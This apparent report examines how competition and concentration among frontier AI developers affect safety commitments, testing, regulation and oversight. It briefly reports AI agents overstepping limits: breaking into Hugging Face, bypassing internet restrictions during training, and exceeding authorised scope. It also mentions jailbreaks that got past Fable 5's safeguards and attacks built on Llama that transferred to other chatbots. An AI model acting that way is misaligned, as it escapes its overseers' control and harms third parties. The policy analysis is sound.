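| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, safety is highest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. The least capable teams therefore take the most risk. When all capabilities are public, the best team chooses a safety level of Δ / e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. At full enmity (e = 1), a team that leads by 0.3 can raise its safety level only to 0.3 before a rival that takes no precautions would draw level.

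More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety. With µ = 5 (the importance of skill) and e = 0.5 (the enmity between teams), the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. In most other cases, encouraging teams to merge would reduce the risk, and so would building trust between them.

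### How closely the model fits the industry

The model assumes a single race with one prize. In the real market, the revenue leader changed in 2026, and a developer that loses one round can win the next, so it has less reason to risk everything now. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model also assumes that every team gets a payoff of zero after a disaster. That might be true of a pandemic caused with an AI's help, but it isn't true of minor failures, such as a chatbot insulting customers.

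*To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that unsafe developers alone bear the risk, though they move faster and avoid the cost of precautions. This gives them a selfish reason to be careful. If both models are partly right, competition should do the most harm to alignment research and dangerous-capability tests, which mainly protect people who are not the company's customers, and the least to work that prevents faults for which customers and courts punish the company.

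*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which developers race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is. If the disaster would hit every developer regardless of who caused it, a developer that waits gives up the prize and is still exposed to the danger.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the idea that racing is in a developer's or country's own interest, arguing that people overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, executives who are convinced a race is unavoidable may help cause it. All these works are based on assumptions, so they can show how competition might weaken safety but not how much it has at any company.

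### What a firm without rivals can neglect

Vipra and Korinek agree that competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research, but they also see dangers in concentration. A monopolist has less reason to improve its product, including its privacy safeguards, because its customers cannot easily leave. It also has more money for lobbying, which increases the risk that regulators will come to serve the firms they regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture.

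Concentration also reduces the influence of staff, because threatening to join a competitor is one of the few ways safety researchers can put pressure on an employer. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 because his team could not get enough compute, he was doing similar work at Anthropic within weeks. If there had been only one developer, he would have had to accept the situation or stop working on frontier AI.

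Concentration could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. A firm with monopoly profits can pay for larger training runs, and it can use its buying power to corner the supply of chips and talent. But a monopolist also tends to sell less at a higher price. Vipra and Korinek note that this could be an advantage if each use of a model carries some risk for other people.

A fault in a widely used model, such as one caused by tampering with its training data, can spread to every product built on it. Suppose that any model has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year, and that 100 hospitals rely on AI. If they all use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. If ten models serve ten hospitals each and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one group fails rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, but a failure of all 100 is practically impossible.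 The average number of failures is one hospital a year in both cases.

Faults in different developers' models are not independent. Vipra and Korinek describe researchers who used the published parameters of Meta's Llama to design attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Several developers using similar methods therefore protect less against a common failure than their number suggests.

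### The case for a careful leader

If competition makes developers careless, perhaps the most careful one should stay ahead. Vipra and Korinek prefer a monopoly by a responsible developer to breakneck competition, because a monopoly gives society time to understand and regulate the technology. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* offers some support, since a larger lead lets the winner take more precautions when capabilities are public.

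In that model, though, any team with a large lead is careful, whatever its values. Real companies can use a lead for other things. OpenAI was the clear market leader when it promised compute to its Superalignment team in 2023, yet the team seems not to have received the promised amount. This is an imperfect test, because competitors were gaining on OpenAI by the time the team closed.

The argument also depends on outsiders being able to tell which developer is most careful. Vipra and Korinek point out that the companies that declare safety their priority also have investors and a profit motive, which may dilute that priority. Even a careful leader does not fully control its own safety. In the Llama attacks, a less cautious company's release weakened the protections on other companies' models.

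A developer that thinks AI will be safer with a careful company like itself in the lead has a reason to keep up with the frontier, even when it thinks the frontier is moving too fast. Outsiders may find it hard to distinguish its behaviour from that of a company that simply wants to win. If its rivals believe the same about themselves, each company will think it is improving safety by moving quickly.

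### Pause pledges that depend on competitors

The most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments comes from Anthropic. Its 2023 safety framework implied that the company would pause if it could not keep its models' risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with promises that depend on what other developers do. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

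| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
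| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table contains no commitment to delay in what may be the most likely case, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. The bar for a "highly capable" model is also very high. Such a model must be able to fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development.

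The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version. The clause originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to reach one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

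The old policy could also discourage Anthropic from being honest, because announcing that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

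Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still objected that publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable, while releasing the model anyway, would alarm people less than a pause would. They also suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, whatever its competitors did. Such a promise would have cost much less than a pause, and outsiders could have checked it.

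In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises by any AI developer worthless. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but Anthropic also has a reason to blame competitors, since doing so is less embarrassing than other explanations for dropping a promise.

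In April 2025, OpenAI made its safety requirements partly dependent on competitors, and critics objected to the new wording, according to Fortune (2025). Under the revised framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from weakening its requirements without public notice, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

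METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's framework had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. METR's count did not measure how easily a company could set these conditions aside. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

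Imitation can also strengthen safety work. Eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first, and Anthropic's promise to adopt rivals' better safeguards could make competition useful. But the promise applies only when the improvement costs Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, so it will mostly spread precautions that are already affordable.

### The pauses of 2026

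In the second half of 2026, the two largest independent developers stopped some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

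On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

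In April, Anthropic said it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and in November it delayed training its latest model. Losing the old pledge therefore did not stop Anthropic from pausing, but the decision is now more clearly up to the company.

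These pauses count against the claim that no developer can afford to stop while others continue. OpenAI paused in August and September, and its revenue grew by nearly half that quarter. But revenue comes from models already on sale, so any loss from releasing the next model late would appear only in later quarters.

OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents, one of which had harmed another company. A framework is supposed to make a developer stop earlier, when tests show a danger that has not yet caused harm. The shelved release comes closest to this, because OpenAI acted on internal tests. But few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI could have made the same decision for commercial reasons.

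### Testing time and safety documents

If competition is weakening safety work, tests should become shorter and reports should appear later or contain less. The published data show little about how test times have changed. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, the two companies that said how long an outside evaluator had continuous access before release both chose "more than two weeks", which on the survey's scale means three weeks at most. One survey cannot show a trend, but later ones could, because the institute asks largely the same questions each time.

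OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work after the model was in broad use inside the company. A competitive developer has a reason to use a model before testing ends, since a better model helps its engineers immediately. But the tests came too late to prevent any harm from that internal use.

Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, and that the summary published with the model did not mention them. It had described such changes in a fuller report on the previous version. Small changes probably carry little risk, but readers could not know that the tested and released models differed.

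None of the nine companies had conducted human uplift trials on the flagship models that the institute examined. These trials require time and recruits, so a developer in a hurry has good reason to skip them. But a company might also find them too expensive or consider other tests sufficient, so their absence does not prove that haste was the reason.

In a review of its first year under its framework, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. This explanation is reasonable, because a fixed schedule can lead to hasty work even without a competitor. But the change also let Anthropic go longer between compulsory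 tests while its models were improving quickly.

### The Summer 2026 safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests of dangerous capabilities to the protection of whistleblowers. The best company received a C+:

| Developer | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Previous grade (winter 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
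| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C fits the scale better because a C+ begins at 2.3 and the institute rounded other scores down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, fell short of the 2.7 needed for a B−.

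The companies scored worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as people. No company scored above a D+ in this category. Reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself.

The method has several weaknesses. Each reviewer graded only some of the areas and could decide how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones secret, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The evidence came mostly from public documents and the companies' own answers, which the institute could not verify. A secretive company with good practices would therefore score badly. xAI fell from a D to an F when, for the first time since the original edition, it did not return the survey, so some of the fall may reflect the missing answers.

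Some indicators also reward agreement with a policy. One measures whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute campaigns on such questions. A reader who opposes a ban might want to remove that indicator, though removing one of 37 would probably change few grades.

The three highest grades went to companies at the front of the market, and several of the lowest went to companies trying to catch up. This doesn't fit a simple account in which cautious companies lose out to competitors. It resembles the case in *Racing to the Precipice* in which each team knows its own capability and the weakest teams take the most risk. But leading companies also have more money for safety work and get more attention from journalists and regulators, which could produce the same pattern without a race.

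### Whether safety staffing predicts results

Four of the graded developers also appear in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the forum post that estimated their technical safety staff:

| Developer | Technical safety researchers, 2025 estimate | Institute's score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 5 | 1.32 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those would match the staff ranking at least this closely, so a random ranking would do so one time in six. xAI, with two or three safety staff for most of 2025 and a score of 0.65, fits the pattern. Z.ai fits less well, because it reported more than ten people but scored below Meta.

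The two measures also overlap. The forum post's estimates are based partly on published safety research, for which the institute also gives companies credit. Its reviewers also slightly raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for having dedicated safety teams. A company that publishes many safety papers would look well staffed in the first measure and responsible in the second, even if the papers had no effect on its products.

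The institute's index mostly measures practices and disclosure, and neither the forum post nor the Glass.ai count measures harm. None of them links the size of a safety team to how often a company's models cause harm. To do that, researchers would need several years of staff numbers by team and a consistent record of incidents, and they would have to adjust for how widely people use each company's models.

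Even with these data, comparing team sizes with incident counts could mislead. If one company has 200 safety staff and reports 50 incidents, while another has three and reports five, the first may only be detecting a larger share of its incidents. Companies may also hire safety staff in response to an accident, which would make large teams appear to cause accidents. A better test would compare faults that outsiders found after release, since those counts depend less on the size of a company's own team.

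### Why timing does not show a cause

Safety reorganisations often happen close to a product launch, an incident or a share sale, and reports tend to mention the two together. Such coincidences are common in an industry that moves this quickly. If a developer releases an important model every 60 days, a reorganisation on a random date has a 70% chance of falling within three weeks of a release, before or after, because 42 of every 60 days do.

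The order of events can mislead as well. Executives may have planned a change months before the event that seems to explain it. A third factor can cause both the event and the change, as when a company short of cash hurries a product to market and lays off staff in the same month.

Stronger evidence would come from documents written before the decision, or from a comparison with similar teams at companies that faced less pressure. In a 2022 recording, a Microsoft executive told the company's ethics team about pressure to ship new models. The recording is useful because it describes the pressure at the time of the reorganisation. But it doesn't show that Microsoft would have kept the team together without competition, since the company laid off the last members during company-wide cuts.

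## What dependence on a few developers does to outside oversight

Governments, courts and outside testers can also make developers more careful. With so few developers, officials know whom to inspect. But they depend on those same companies for information, permission to run tests and sometimes the wording of the law.

### Which companies the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with nearly the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), these companies train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU's AI Act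 has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold.

| Law | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
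| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents |

WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York also requires one outside audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California, and a law firm is more likely than a news outlet to be right about a statute.

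National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the Illinois law will cover only a handful of developers for now. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the revenue threshold. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so xAI's total includes SpaceX's. Because the threshold is based on revenue, a well-funded developer with a dangerous model but no product to sell would escape the heaviest duties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposed federal law would close that gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

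The compute threshold has a gap as well. A common rule of thumb for the operations needed in pre-training is:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

Training a model that uses a trillion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just under the American threshold and nine times the European one. Training a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 50 billion parameters per token on the same data takes 4.5 × 10²⁴, which is below both. Efficient designs could therefore take capable models outside these laws, unless regulators lower the thresholds or test for capability directly.

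The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Anthropic took in $3 million every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Publicity may matter more than the fines. From 2027 the Illinois law also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general will be able to hold a company to its safety framework.

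None of the three state laws sets a minimum number of safety staff. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closer. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should give the people responsible for large-scale risks enough staff, money, compute and access to information. The chapter sets no number or ratio, so European officials have to judge what is enough. xAI signed this chapter in 2025, when its safety team had two or three people. Meta refused to sign the code.

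### What only insiders know

Incident reporting rules depend on what the developer notices. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that a serious incident has occurred. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 break-in about a week before OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it. A company that monitors its agents poorly would form that belief later, or never.

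Many incidents also fall below the legal definition of catastrophe. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) objects that the Hugging Face break-in would not have counted, because it caused neither $1 billion of damage nor 50 deaths. Illinois goes somewhat further by also requiring a developer to report when a model, outside a test, deceives it to evade controls. This applies only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

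AI agents make outsiders more dependent on company records. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake on the way. Only a record of all its steps would reveal the mistake, and the developer usually holds that record.

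Employees can tell outsiders what the records contain, so legal protection for whistleblowers matters more when few companies hold the information. California's law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager with power to act. Most safety researchers would qualify. An engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, probably would not, though he could still use California's general law for employees who report illegal conduct.

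The list of protected recipients leaves out journalists and private evaluators, so it probably would not have covered the messages to METR that Tomek Korbak says led OpenAI to dismiss him in October. Illinois will require large developers to set up channels for anonymous internal reports and will forbid retaliation, but only from 2028. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

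These laws restrain a whistleblower's current employer but do little to stop other developers from quietly declining to hire the person. That would matter less in an industry with hundreds of employers, but a specialist in frontier models has perhaps five or ten to choose from.

### The American testing centre

A government can reduce its dependence on company reports by testing models itself. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) describes a centre with a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent published research. Its British counterpart has about eight times the budget.

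Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the American centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. These figures differ from the previous account's, but both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

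In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

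Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political staff could soften or suppress findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had softened a finding.

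Members of both parties support more funding for the centre. A pending House bill would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work will need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount and then withdrew it, partly because House rules cap what such a bill can grant.

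Having few developers helps an office this small, because a few dozen testers could follow the main releases of five companies but not of fifty. But the centre tests by voluntary agreement, and neither the developers nor other federal agencies have to act on what it finds. If one of five developers withdrew, the government could lose access to a large part of the frontier.

Transformer also compared the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The reports list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. That may reflect the difference in resources, though the companies may have received findings from the American centre and not published them.

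### Evaluators who need permission

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no legal right to see a model. The developer chooses the evaluator and decides which versions and records it may study, for how long, and what it may publish. According to the Associated Press, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both promoted independent evaluation, but their companies can limit evaluators' access or stop working with them. OpenAI's dispute with METR over the Hugging Face records was about limits on access.

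Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a long period, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. They can see training decisions and follow up on warnings, but they also need the developer's goodwill every day and may come to see problems as the developer does.

When there are few developers, any evaluator they pay is less independent. If an evaluator has 40 clients of equal size and loses one after a harsh report, it loses 2.5% of its income. With four clients, it would lose 25%. The developers also talk to each other, so an evaluator with a reputation for being difficult could lose more than one contract.

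Government licences for auditors could counter some of this pressure by setting a minimum standard that no client can negotiate away. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who calls licensing the bare minimum because unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. A draft by Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the testing centre license auditors, but developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

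TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, objected to compulsory audits in Illinois for a different reason, saying they would require private firms to make highly subjective judgements. The objection has some merit, because auditors have no agreed standard for whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But they can check fairly easily whether a company ran the tests it promised, and the Illinois audit mostly concerns compliance of this kind.

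### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government has shown that it can stop a frontier model quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

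The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and reach the cyber abilities of the underlying Mythos model. If the report is right, even a warning from outside Anthropic came from a company that is its investor, supplier and competitor.

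Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported Anthropic's argument that the standard would halt nearly all new frontier releases if it were applied to everyone. Anthropic was losing customers, so it had a strong reason to play down the flaw. But if its comparison with GPT-5.5 was accurate, suspending Fable alone removed little danger.

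The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to give federal reviewers future models before release. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. If the rate were exactly 99%, someone making 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the company also has to notice and ban people who keep trying.

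The government's own experts seem to have had little influence on either decision. The testing centre apparently examined the model days before the order, but Transformer describes the outcome as a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Export controls were also a poor fit. They exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they give officials no test for whether a model is too dangerous for Americans to use. The government had a softer option too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

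A single letter to one company led to the withdrawal of a model that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people used. The speed of the withdrawal depended on the market's structure, because no letter could have recalled an open-weight model. But a halt is also more disruptive when many customers rely on one supplier. Several news outlets attributed the reversal of the withdrawal partly to complaints from industry and worries about foreign competitors, though officials did not confirm this.

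### The White House Accord

Three months later the administration chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has four layers of control:

| Layer | What the company promises |
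|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the same controls independently |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and see that the company acts on them |

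The internal team would give safety staff a recognised route to the board, which some of them have lacked. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method and leaves the signatories to develop standards at regular meetings. It also doesn't give anyone outside a company the power to stop a model. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

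### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

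Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge at the federal district court in Washington before it could act. Evaluators registered with the department would inspect developers regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, including much of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

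Wiblin objects most to the stop orders. The government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge would give no weight to the department's expertise. Each order would expire after 45 days, so the government would have to prove its case about four times to maintain a six-month halt. Wiblin also doubts whether a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as "present or impending". Such a risk is far worse in expected value than 51 certain deaths, but the draft's test depends on imminence as well as scale.

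Another critic, Nathan Calvin, pointed out that the draft required the court to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer but listed no considerations in favor of a halt. He was also angry about a clause that seemed meant to stop states from suspending models, even by court order. As written, the clause would have had no effect, because it was not connected to the part of the draft that overrides state law. Whether states can suspend models is already a practical question, because eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop further tests of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

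Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as a first translation of the company's June proposals into legal language. He said the power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that nobody can use it. The draft took its damage threshold from California law. It would let a court halt a model that a developer used only internally, which thezvi, a severe critic, called a big improvement. Cimino promised to clarify that states could regulate evaluators and a developer's ability to shut a model down.

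That promise did not extend to letting states order a halt. In June Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. By that standard, whether states should keep it depends on whether this draft is strong. Bullock found the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than other developers' efforts. But he considered its emergency powers and regulators' scope to write detailed rules weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in the House that summer. He thought the draft's provisions on auditors' access to information were better than the Act's.

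Anthropic has an understandable reason to distrust a president's discretion, after losing two models for 18 days because of a letter. But Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, an administration that disliked Anthropic could send another such letter, while officials with a sincere safety concern would face the demanding new procedure. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, so that a halt would not depend on the Commerce Secretary alone.

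### Lobbying and regulatory capture

A company that sends Congress a draft bill about its own conduct is lobbying, but that is not regulatory capture unless officials are serving the companies at the public's expense. Legislators need facts that companies know about their models, and with so few developers, they have few other sources.

Some evidence supports this. Trump's first two senior AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from venture capital rather than the technical evaluation of models. xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case against the state within two weeks, and the court soon halted enforcement, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally opposes such regulation. Colorado's law concerns AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case is clearer evidence of government support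 for a developer's position than of neglect of catastrophic risk.

The administration has also treated one of the largest developers harshly, which fits favouritism towards some companies better than simple capture by the industry. Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason for removing Burns from the testing centre. Such favouritism is easier in a small industry, because officials deal with each company individually.

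Political spending has not reliably produced the result donors wanted. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections to oppose AI regulation, then took back $25 million, according to a journalist's report that thezvi quotes. Illinois passed its law with Anthropic's support, despite TechNet's objections to the audits. Governor JB Pritzker said many in Washington were "captive to special interests", but he was explaining why his state had acted first, and he offered no evidence about particular votes.

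Regulation can also protect large companies from new ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year regardless of a developer's size, it would take 4% of the revenue of a company just over the Illinois threshold, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Developers below the threshold escape most of the cost, so the law would do little to keep start-ups out but would be somewhat more of a burden on those that have begun to succeed. Anthropic's support for state laws may be sincere and still serve its commercial interest.

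### Control over the companies as political power

A government that controlled a few developers might gain much more than influence over AI safety, because their models can find flaws in software, analyse intercepted messages and do work that would otherwise need thousands of willing officials. Wiblin thinks the most dangerous option is to give control of these companies to the people who already command the armed forces and intelligence services, and he would rather leave more of the regulation to states such as California.

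The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a concrete example of the concern. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic argued that these measures were retaliation for its public criticism. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge suspended them as probably unlawful, according to Faegre Drinker's *National policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments* (2026).

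Competition weakens each developer's power to block a government's request, and it also makes it harder for the government to monopolise the technology. If each developer has an even chance of refusing a request, a government with only one developer to ask fails half the time. With four independent developers, all of them refuse only about 6% of the time. But a government that puts enough pressure on a single dominant developer controls the whole technology. With four, it would have to do the same to all of them to keep the technology from its opponents.

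Putting AI under national security officials also makes outside oversight harder. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that this approach favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some secrecy is justified, since a published report on a jailbreak could teach people to use it. But the courts could review the measures against Anthropic because the company knew about them and sued, and people who never learn how an agency uses a model cannot challenge that use in court.

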